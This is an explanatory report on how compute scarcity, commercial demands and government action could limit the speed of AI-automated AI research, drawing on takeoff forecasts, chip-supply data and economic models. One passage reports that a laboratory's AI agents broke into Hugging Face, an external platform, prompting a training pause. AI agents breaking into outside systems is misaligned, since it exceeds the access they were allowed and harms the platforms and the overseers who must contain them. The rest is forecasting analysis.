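# Compute limits, commercial demands and government action as constraints on the speed of AI research

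## What are the three constraints, and what would they slow?

AI laboratories now use AI systems for a good deal of their own research. Some forecasters expect a feedback loop in which better systems speed up research, and faster research produces still better systems. The speed of that loop depends on three constraints as well as on how capable the systems are. Research needs computing power, or compute, to run experiments. Laboratories also sell products, which use chips and staff that research needs. And governments can restrict which chips a laboratory buys, what it trains and what it releases.

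An early statement of all three constraints came from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to one of the fastest forecasts. That forecast was AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and far exceed human ability by the end of 2027. FutureSearch had co-written its *Timelines Forecast*, which estimates when a laboratory will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. On the day the scenario appeared, FutureSearch also published its disagreements in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) thought that even if events followed the scenario's path, they would come much later than it predicted.

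Schwarz and colleagues wrote that AI research, unlike chess or poetry, depends on real-world experiments that take weeks, months or years to produce results that can guide the next step. Researchers also need a lot of context about their organisation and colleagues. AI 2027 had allowed for these delays, but perhaps not enough. The scenario also needs at least one leading laboratory to put most of its resources into AI for its own internal use, and Schwarz and colleagues doubted that many would. OpenAI, the most likely candidate, had until then talked more about consumer revenue than about transforming the world.

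The government constraint follows partly from the other two. In AI 2027, the US government steps in seriously only when AI is already very capable and dangerous. If compute limits and commercial demands slow research, the government has more time to act before then. To show how much governments could matter, FutureSearch cited tariffs enacted the day before, which it took to fall on foreign semiconductor suppliers. AI 2027 left out this sort of intervention for the sake of the narrative, but FutureSearch thought it might be "the single most important consideration on how things play out."

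The company's own numbers gave these reasons a smaller role than the headline did. Schwarz, in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*, went through the forecast piece by piece. FutureSearch's model had a median date of January 2032 for the superhuman coder, and most of its distance from the AI Futures forecast came from engineering: 14 extra months for learning to work without ready feedback such as automatic tests, 8 for handling large codebases, 7 for bringing down cost and raising speed, and 10 for other gaps, with communication between AI agents as the top suspect. Slow experiments are in there somewhere. If a task takes a person six months, Schwarz reasoned, building an AI to do it can hardly go much faster when people need those six months to check the output. Government action, geopolitical trouble, stumbles by the laboratories and their other priorities together added about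 one more year. (The full median was November 2033, so "about a year" looks a little low.)

A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) still called the three constraints "very real", but questioned whether they would slow development much. It also moved its author's personal forecast from 2032 to 2031. The constraints can be real without slowing development much, because the delay from each depends on which part of a laboratory's work it affects.

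### How a laboratory improves a model

Suppose a researcher thinks of a better way to mix a model's training data. The idea begins as code and a tiny test run, mostly to find bugs. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month in which each team does about one small training run a week, with these tiny runs in between. Ideas that survive go to larger experiments, and the best of them end up in the final training run, the long computation that produces the model the laboratory then tests and releases. While one team writes code or studies its results, the chips run another team's experiment, so little compute sits idle.

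OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar chain of work inside a laboratory. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge what works into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process. OpenAI sorts the work its staff give to AI agents into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate), taken from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. Epoch AI, a research institute, created these categories because the standard occupational database, O\*NET, describes research jobs too vaguely to track their automation.

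Every test requires compute, and larger tests require more. Kokotajlo and Lifland picture most of a project's compute going into the final training run, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If the estimate is right, a shortage of chips would mainly mean fewer or smaller experiments. Laboratories also need compute for inference, which is running trained models, either for customers or as automated researchers.

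AI research needs staff to choose experiments, code them and interpret the results. Developers also need these people, as well as chips, for their products. Automation could make such labour plentiful. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that one leading developer's present compute could sustain an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, if running such systems takes about as much compute as running today's. That workforce would still need chips for its experiments, in addition to those it runs on.

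The need for permission can slow AI research at almost any stage. A government may stop a laboratory from buying chips or building a data centre, set conditions on training, or hold back a release. A laboratory's own safety rules apply at the same stages, and in practice can be hard to separate from government restrictions. Cunningham and colleagues identify a shortage of good training data as another possible bottleneck, so removing all three of FutureSearch's constraints would not guarantee fast progress.

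### What the forecasts measure

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a laboratory reach the same capability with less training compute. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match the performance of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. If a laboratory doubles its training compute while its methods become three times as efficient, it has six times as much effective compute as before.

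Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Forecasters disagree about how long it would last. The fastest scenarios depend on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating rate without additional hardware. Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because a laboratory can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

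The progress multiplier measures how much AI speeds up research. It compares a leading laboratory that uses AI in its research with a twin that may not use any AI system made after 2024, when neither may add much compute. If the twin needs five weeks to make the algorithmic progress that the other makes in one, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier covers only software. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to growth in training compute, and *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* gives a similar guess, that software has driven about half. With that split, a software multiplier of 10 makes AI as a whole improve about 5.5 times as fast, if compute keeps growing at its old rate.

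None of this guarantees an explosion, so Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter test, self-sustaining acceleration, which requires progress to keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. A laboratory could automate all of its research and still fail the test if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than its AI researchers improved.

### Capping, slowing and stopping research

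A constraint can put a ceiling on the speed of research, lower it by some fraction, or stop the work for a time.

The arithmetic of ceilings comes from computing. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives the 1967 source of Amdahl's law, by which the part of a job that has to run in sequence limits how much parallel processors can speed up the whole. The same reasoning works for a research project. Say the project takes 100 days, of which 60 go on coding and analysis and 40 on waiting for training runs that nobody can shorten. If AI does the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 46 days and goes 2.2 times as fast. A hundredfold improvement brings it down to 40.6 days. Even if coding and analysis took no time at all, 40 days would remain, so the project can go at most 2.5 times faster. In general, if a fraction *f* of the time cannot shrink and the rest goes *s* times faster,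 then

speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *s*),

which can never exceed 1/*f*.

Anthropic has run into a ceiling of this kind. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that human review of the code had become a new bottleneck. An automated reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs before they merge. A ceiling like this can rise when someone finds a way to speed up the slow step.

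Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only about 5 times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss them and decide what to try next. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay written in reply to the scenario, objects to the later multipliers it assumes, which climb as high as 2,000. By Amdahl's law, a 2,000-fold speed-up would require the part of the work that cannot be sped up to be less than 0.05% of the total, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year. The essay lists many tasks that might resist speeding up, including cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety.

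The scenario's answer to this objection uses the example of an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, a strict reading of Amdahl's law allows at most a doubling of speed. But a laboratory that chose much better experiments could more than double its progress, because each one would teach it more. This argument seems right as far as it goes, since Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job and a research programme can change which experiments it runs.

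*The Novelty Bottleneck* pairs Amdahl's law with a counterpoint from 1988, Gustafson's law, which is about taking on a bigger problem instead of finishing the same one sooner. The essay's author replied that AI research involves many different activities, that overall progress is not simply the product of progress in each, and that skill at choosing experiments will probably arrive late.

In the comments the author gave some ground, agreeing that the Amdahl argument rested mainly on a misunderstanding of AI 2027's milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" in the scenario has to match the best humans at practically everything the research involves, so by definition few slow human tasks remain. That moves the difficulty to the question of when such a system arrives. Another commenter thought the essay had neglected compute. Copy the best 1,000 mathematicians a billion times each, run them at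 1,000 times human speed, and pure mathematics should advance more than 1,000 times faster. AI research differs because its ideas need testing on chips. (Economists study how far thinking can replace testing with a CES function, a formula for how easily one input substitutes for another.)

Losing chips usually slows research without stopping it. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a leading laboratory with a tenth of its compute would work at 40% of its former pace. The evidence is thin. An informal poll of six AI safety researchers gave a median of 60%, and the two forecasters lowered it because frontier research depends more heavily on compute. If the same relationship held for smaller cuts, a laboratory that gave half of its research chips to a product team would work at about three quarters of its former pace.

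In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Compute for that kind of training fell sharply. In August, OpenAI imposed a narrower restriction, confining its Astra model to more secure research environments. The chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, so the total was almost unchanged. A halt on one model can therefore leave a laboratory's other research running, or even give it more chips.

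These effects change differently as AI speeds up research. A ceiling has no effect until research gets near it, and after that better AI researchers add almost nothing unless they can raise it. A fractional loss removes the same share of progress at any speed. A two-week halt always lasts two weeks on the calendar, but at a progress multiplier of 5 it loses as much progress as unaided research would make in ten weeks, which matters a great deal if a rival keeps working.

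### Research, release and the economy

Research inside a laboratory, the public release of models and the effect of AI on the economy can all move at different speeds. Anthropic's researchers, for example, were using its Mythos Preview model before the public could. According to FutureSearch, the company limited the model to roughly 40 organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, but its own researchers kept their access. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as with no AI, though Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower.

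A laboratory might even release fewer models to speed up its research. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, expects that companies would release few new models during an intelligence explosion because they would rather spend the resources on accelerating it. He also separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as compute, from bottlenecks to automating the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. Sceptics who take both kinds seriously expect a takeoff lasting decades. Alexander thinks research could get past the compute bottleneck while the wider economy changed little.

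The model by Cunningham and colleagues allows for a similar possibility. AI might become very good at the narrow skills that improve algorithms, where a computer can check the answer quickly, without improving as much at the broader skills that most of the economy pays for. Some delays also don't depend on skill. Anthropic's examples include the decades it takes to learn the effects of a drug's long-term use, and elections, which can't be held sooner than a constitution allows.

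AI would continue to change the economy even if research stopped completely. Anthropic expects major economic changes even if model capabilities froze at their mid-2026 level, because businesses have barely begun to use existing models. Over longer periods, however, research depends more on releases, because income from released models pays for chips. A laboratory that could not release anything for long enough would eventually have less to spend on experiments.

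## What does AI research use compute for, and how scarce is it?

An AI laboratory uses its chips for final training runs, for experiments, and to run finished models for its own researchers and for customers. Experiments include small tests, failed runs, unreleased models and generating synthetic training data. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips among these uses, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaked accounts and stock-market filings.

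### Where a laboratory's compute goes

The estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 started from leaked spending figures. Journalists reported that the company spent $3 billion that year on compute for training, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on "research compute", which OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that this cost was spread over two years, so it doubled the $1 billion and added the $3 billion for training, for a total of $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute.

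It then estimated the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, by far the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million. Smaller models such as GPT-4o bring the total to roughly $500 million.

Each step could be wrong. The leaked documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates "training" from "research". If the research item covered four years instead of two, R&D compute would total about $7 billion and the final runs' share would be 7%. If GPT-4.5 cost twice as much as the middle estimate, the final runs' share would be 18%, still far less than the share for experiments.

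OpenAI in 2024 might have been an exception. In January 2026, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the filings to repeat the estimate. To estimate training costs, they divided the number of arithmetic operations used to train each released model by the speed at which chips work in practice, then multiplied the resulting hours by a rental price. Because the speed and the price are uncertain, they ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values.

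Final training runs made up 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, which is a little too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Companies behind the frontier ought to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has worked for the leaders, so final runs should take up a larger share of their spending. Only MiniMax's share fits that expectation.

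These figures are shares of spending. Experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending because they use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Chips sit idle between tests, jobs crash, and people stop to debug. Spending is probably the better measure for judging scarcity, because a chip that sits idle while somebody fixes a bug is still unavailable to everyone else.

The best-measured case is a much smaller project, Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted its chip hours in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. Of the 8.34 million hours they counted, 82.2% went on development and the rest on final runs. They left out a further 4.9 million hours, on a different kind of chip, that produced artificial training data. The development share was about half for an earlier set of models. Morrison and colleagues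 attribute the rise to extra training stages, because Olmo 3 had at least six major rounds of trial and error, while a project that only pretrains a model has one.

Customers' use of models is taking a growing share of the chips, which leaves a smaller share for research. In 2024 it accounted for just over a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending, excluding Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. By 2025 the split between R&D and inference was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

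Running models as researchers is the use of compute that matters most to takeoff forecasts, and it is also the least documented. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on it, although OpenAI has said that coding agents' share of its research compute is rising steeply. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company, once it had turned to automating its research, would use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data, and only 5–10% for running the AI researchers. If that is about right, running automated researchers would take much less compute than their experiments.

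### Why experiments need so much

Experiments take a lot of compute because small models often don't behave like large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better pretraining methods raised efficiency by a factor of 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Over three years, that compounds to a factor of about 3.4 in small models and almost 16 in large ones. A laboratory that tested its ideas only on small models would miss most of the gain and might reject some of the best ideas. It therefore has to repeat promising tests on larger models, which takes more compute at each step.

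Laboratories also have to repeat tests at the same size. Pretraining had the lowest development share of any Olmo 3 stage, 68.5%, because its final run was so large. The share was above 91% in every later stage. The project's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), explains that the theory of these later stages is less developed, particularly for reinforcement learning, so the team had to run several experiments to find the right settings for each base model. Some runs also go wrong. The final reinforcement learning run for the first large Olmo 3 reasoning model took about five days, and the team lost at least one of those days to instability.

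Another reason reinforcement learning uses so much compute is that the model has to write out attempts at a problem before the training software can score them and adjust the model. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote many attempts, averaging more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments) each. For the larger model, writing the attempts used 87% of the energy in the training stages specific to reasoning, while the chips that adjusted the model sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for text. Those stages used 17 times as much energy as the equivalent stages for a version that answers without lengthy reasoning. Writing attempts is the same kind of computation as serving customers, which makes the distinction between training and inference less clear.

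OpenAI seems to have run into these costs with GPT-5. Every earlier GPT had used more training compute than the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less. Until about September 2024, laboratories typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, as for the post-training that follows. New reasoning methods then made post-training far more valuable. In Epoch AI's illustrative round numbers, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

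Applying the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5 might have produced an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the compute for experiments. The methods needed a lot of testing, and each test takes longer and costs more on a bigger model. Good practice problems for the model were also scarce. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result as GPT-5 in August 2025.

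Epoch AI inferred this from outside the company, and the exact amounts are uncertain. But OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while its flagship's final training run probably shrank. Someone judging the company's need for chips by its final training runs would have concluded that the need was falling when it was growing.

### How fast supply is growing

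Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. In January 2026 it estimated the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of six to eight months for the doubling time.

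More recent growth has been slower. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. This is consistent with the January figure, which covers the total stock and includes the 2023 surge. The October figure is a better guide to the next few years, because the total stock eventually grows at about the same rate as the yearly additions to it. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

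Leading laboratories' compute has grown faster than the world total. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, 17 times as many. Part of that growth came from taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't go on for long. Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading laboratories (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or some 40% of the world total. If all five quadrupled their compute every year while the world's grew 2.5 times, they would need every AI chip within about two years. After that, in Epoch AI's view, they could keep up the pace only if the whole buildout accelerated, and capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year.

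### What limits the supply

An AI chip is made from a processor, fast memory and packaging that joins the two, and running it takes a building with enough electricity. Computing capacity can grow only as fast as the slowest-growing of these, so doubling the supply of processors does little good if there is no memory to go with them.

Packaging ran short first. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI processors, also packages them by mounting them beside their memory on a thin layer of silicon, a technique called CoWoS. In late 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used almost all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the shortage easing as TSMC expanded through 2025, so this limit eased within about a year. Demand was still strong in October 2026, when TSMC promised to have enough capacity for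 its customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

Memory then became the tightest limit, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and by May 2026 all three had effectively sold out. Each generation of chips also uses more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the machines that print the circuits. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced of those machines.

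Processors were easier to get in 2024 and 2025, because AI used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips), and AI chip designers could get more by outbidding makers of phones and laptops. That slack is disappearing as new AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. In March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) were already writing about shortages of 3-nanometre wafers. New factories take a long time to start production. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports from TSMC's October earnings call that a newly announced 3-nanometre plant in Taiwan will begin volume production in the first half of 2028. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona plant and is installing equipment, but the plant won't reach volume production until the third quarter of 2027.

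The chips also need power, around 1,000 watts each at full load. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the world's AI data centres had reached tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to peak demand in New York State. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, said in April 2026 that data centres took too long to build and that customers had already claimed all the power available through the end of the year (Hindustan Times, *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*). A research group at S&P Global estimates that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of extra data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the chips it expects manufacturers to ship.

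Limited power supply hasn't stopped the biggest projects so far. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Companies that planned early and could pay are still getting electricity, while latecomers wait. Money may also become a limit for the large companies. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected capital spending at five of the biggest cloud companies to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

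### Prices, delays and rationing

Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, but in 2026 they got more expensive. Renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour in April, up from $2.75 two months earlier. By October, a one-year contract for an H100, a chip from 2022, cost 60% more per hour than a year before, according to figures from the consultancy SemiAnalysis in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

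Prices for the H200 and B200 chips more than doubled over the year, though accounts differ on the exact increases. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published price data from Ornn, a company that tracks the market. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* used this data to report increases since January of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143%, 111% and 54% for the same chips. The second set may compare prices with what buyers would have expected after normal ageing, since a16z gave a range of 9% to 143% for that comparison, but this doesn't fully explain the differences.

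The rise wasn't steady. Ornn's prices for the H100 and B200 dipped about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, while Chiam and colleagues reported rising on-demand prices even for chips of the H100's generation, so different parts of the market can evidently move in opposite directions. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that customers were paying $2.74, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53. The price paid was still over a third higher than the $2 or so that Epoch AI treated as typical in its estimate for 2024, even though the chip was now two years older.

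These prices affect smaller customers most. The largest laboratories sign contracts years ahead, so a jump in hourly rates doesn't raise most of their bill. Some companies make the shortage worse by signing up for more capacity than they need because they fear running out. A few startups overestimated demand for their products and ended up reselling chips.

Physical delays are stronger evidence of scarcity. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that developers had announced many projects and then cancelled them or built much less than they promised. Arcee, a startup that makes open models, lost a deal for money and compute when its partner's data centre fell behind schedule. Local opposition and regulation have caused some of the delays. One firm that finds chips for others to rent discovered some in what looked like a converted chicken coop. Cloud companies have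 started asking for contracts of several years, often with as much as 30% up front.

Even the richest companies ration compute among their own researchers. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of modern language models. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, has reportedly been frustrated at how little compute goes to long-term research. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of somewhere between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 chips at the time.

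### Growing fast and still scarce

If the supply of something more than doubles in a year and its price goes up as well, demand must have grown faster still. OpenAI's business customers offer one example. Their use of its models through its programming interface went from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March. That is growth of 2.5 times in under six months, and the world's additions of computing power take about a year to grow as much. (Tokens are an imperfect measure, because the cost of producing one varies with the model and tends to fall.)

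It is less clear how scarce compute is within research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that staff at frontier laboratories grew by a factor of two to three each year from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year, so if its staff grew at a similar rate, it had more compute per employee in 2025 than in 2023. Epoch AI calculates that a laboratory with a million H100 equivalents could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. That is a lot of room for experiments by 2023 standards.

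Researchers still run short because the number of experiments worth doing has grown too. Reasoning methods added a training stage that needs long practice runs, bigger models increased the compute each test needs, and researchers have to check that each improvement works with all the others. AI agents that propose and code experiments will add more experiments to run. Compute is scarce in the sense that researchers have good uses for more of it than they can get, which can be true whether a laboratory has a hundred thousand chips or two million.

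Some of the demand can shift to hardware better suited to it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, accounting for memory and the connections between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating text, so laboratories' usable research compute may have grown more than their raw arithmetic capacity.

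If a laboratory's compute grows as fast as the world's, at 2.5 times a year, it will have about 8% more next month. In the fastest takeoff forecasts, AI multiplies a laboratory's research labour many times over within months. Chip production and power supply cannot expand that quickly, so the laboratory would have to work with roughly the chips it started with.

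## With compute fixed, how much could more researchers speed up progress?

Suppose an AI laboratory automates its research and has a hundred times as much research labour, but no more compute for experiments. Research would go a hundred times faster if it depended only on labour, but hardly any faster if it were already limited by experiments. Whether a software intelligence explosion is possible depends largely on where the actual speedup falls between those extremes.

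Tom Davidson thinks an explosion is plausible, and he considers the shortage of compute the best objection to it. He tried to answer the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he called a rough research note. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI.)

### Why more researchers might not help

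Researchers need compute to test their ideas. A large staff of AI researchers could plan experiments better and waste fewer of them, but eventually the experiments would be about as good as they could be, and more researchers wouldn't help.

Someone who expects an explosion might answer that progress would then carry on at whatever high speed it had reached. The sceptic replies that it would slow down, because ideas get harder to find. Each advance takes more experiments than the one before, and the laboratory can't run more.

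Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy model that leaves out experiments to show how harder ideas affect the pace of research. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

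Eth and Davidson summarise this with a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency (or gains as much in some other way) when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. From past data they guessed that *r* was between 1 and 4, but researchers made that progress while their compute was growing fast. Each new scale of hardware may have brought its own easy discoveries, which a laboratory with fixed hardware wouldn't get. For that case they cut their guess to between 0.5 and 2, so although they take an explosion seriously, they think progress may well not accelerate.

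### Epoch AI's argument from factories

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the economic version of the objection. If researchers' effort were the only input, Epoch AI's earlier estimates would make an explosion about as likely as not. But it thinks research also needs data from experiments. Of the areas of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI concedes that it doesn't show how far thinking could replace them.

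Economists have studied the same question about machines and workers for decades, using a measure called the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 0.7% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.7. When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, so adding a lot of one is not much use without more of the other; when it is above 1, they are substitutes.

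Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it used one for American manufacturing, about 0.7, from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014). It concluded that with a value like that, a software-only explosion would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

The published version of the study gives a slightly lower range, 0.5 to 0.7, which would make the bottleneck tighter. Oberfield and Raval built the figure up from individual factories, using differences in local wages to estimate how readily each one replaced workers with machines. They then added the effect of customers moving to factories that rely more on machines.

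As further evidence, Epoch AI noted that programming libraries, laboratory equipment and language models had already automated a good deal of research without setting off an explosion. This suggests that research tasks depend on one another, though it is weak evidence about compute in particular. Epoch AI called all of this evidence low quality and didn't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more in AI research. It still considered an explosion unlikely by default.

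### The formula and its ceilings

Davidson turned Epoch AI's argument into numbers with the CES function, which economists use to combine two inputs when the elasticity between them is constant:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, *Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is the compute available for research, and *L* is research labour, which after automation means the work of AI systems. All three equal 1 today. The weight *α* (alpha) sets how much compute matters at the start. Davidson uses 0.5, so that 1% more compute and 1% more labour would at first help equally. The parameter *ρ* (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other, and it is tied to the elasticity:

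elasticity = 1 / (1 − ρ)

An elasticity of 1 therefore means *ρ* = 0, and complements have a negative *ρ*. Epoch AI's elasticity of 0.7 gives *ρ* = −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4.

When *ρ* is negative, labour runs into a ceiling. Raising a very large number to a negative power gives a number close to zero, so as *L* grows without limit, the labour term (1 − α)L^ρ disappears. With *K* = 1, what remains is

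highest possible Y = α^(1/ρ).

If *α* is 0.5 and *ρ* is −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 to the power of −5, or 32, so AI researchers could not make research go more than 32 times faster than today, however many there were or however brilliant they were. If *ρ* is −0.4 instead, the ceiling is about 5.7.

The formula would require dividing by zero at *ρ* = 0, but as *ρ* approaches 0 it becomes the simpler Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1 − α). With *α* = 0.5 and fixed compute, speed is then proportional to the square root of labour, so a hundredfold rise in labour makes research 10 times faster, and there is no ceiling on the speed-up. The same rise gives a speed-up of about 6.0 at *ρ* = −0.2 and 3.9 at *ρ* = −0.4.

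| Research labour, compared with today | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 66 | 20 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| No limit | no ceiling | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

Tenfold labour gives much the same answer in most of these columns. The disagreement is about what happens after that.

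The ceiling is very sensitive to *α*, the weight on compute, although Davidson treats it as the less important parameter. At *ρ* = −0.4, an *α* of 0.3 would raise the ceiling to about 20, and an *α* of two thirds would lower it to 2.8. The weight also matters at *ρ* = 0, where there is no ceiling. A summary posted under *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two thirds in that case, which cuts the returns to research effort roughly threefold, to below the level an intelligence explosion needs.

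Davidson couldn't tell how Epoch AI had arrived at less than a tenfold improvement. The figure may mark the point where progress stops accelerating, which comes well before the ceiling. When software becomes 1% more efficient, the same chips can supply 1% more AI labour, which at the start makes research 0.5% faster. At an elasticity of 0.7, once labour has grown fivefold, another 1% of labour makes research only a third of 1% faster. If *r* is 3, that is too little to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. Acceleration would therefore end after a fivefold gain in efficiency, with research going only about twice as fast as at the start.

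### Can factory data tell us about AI research?

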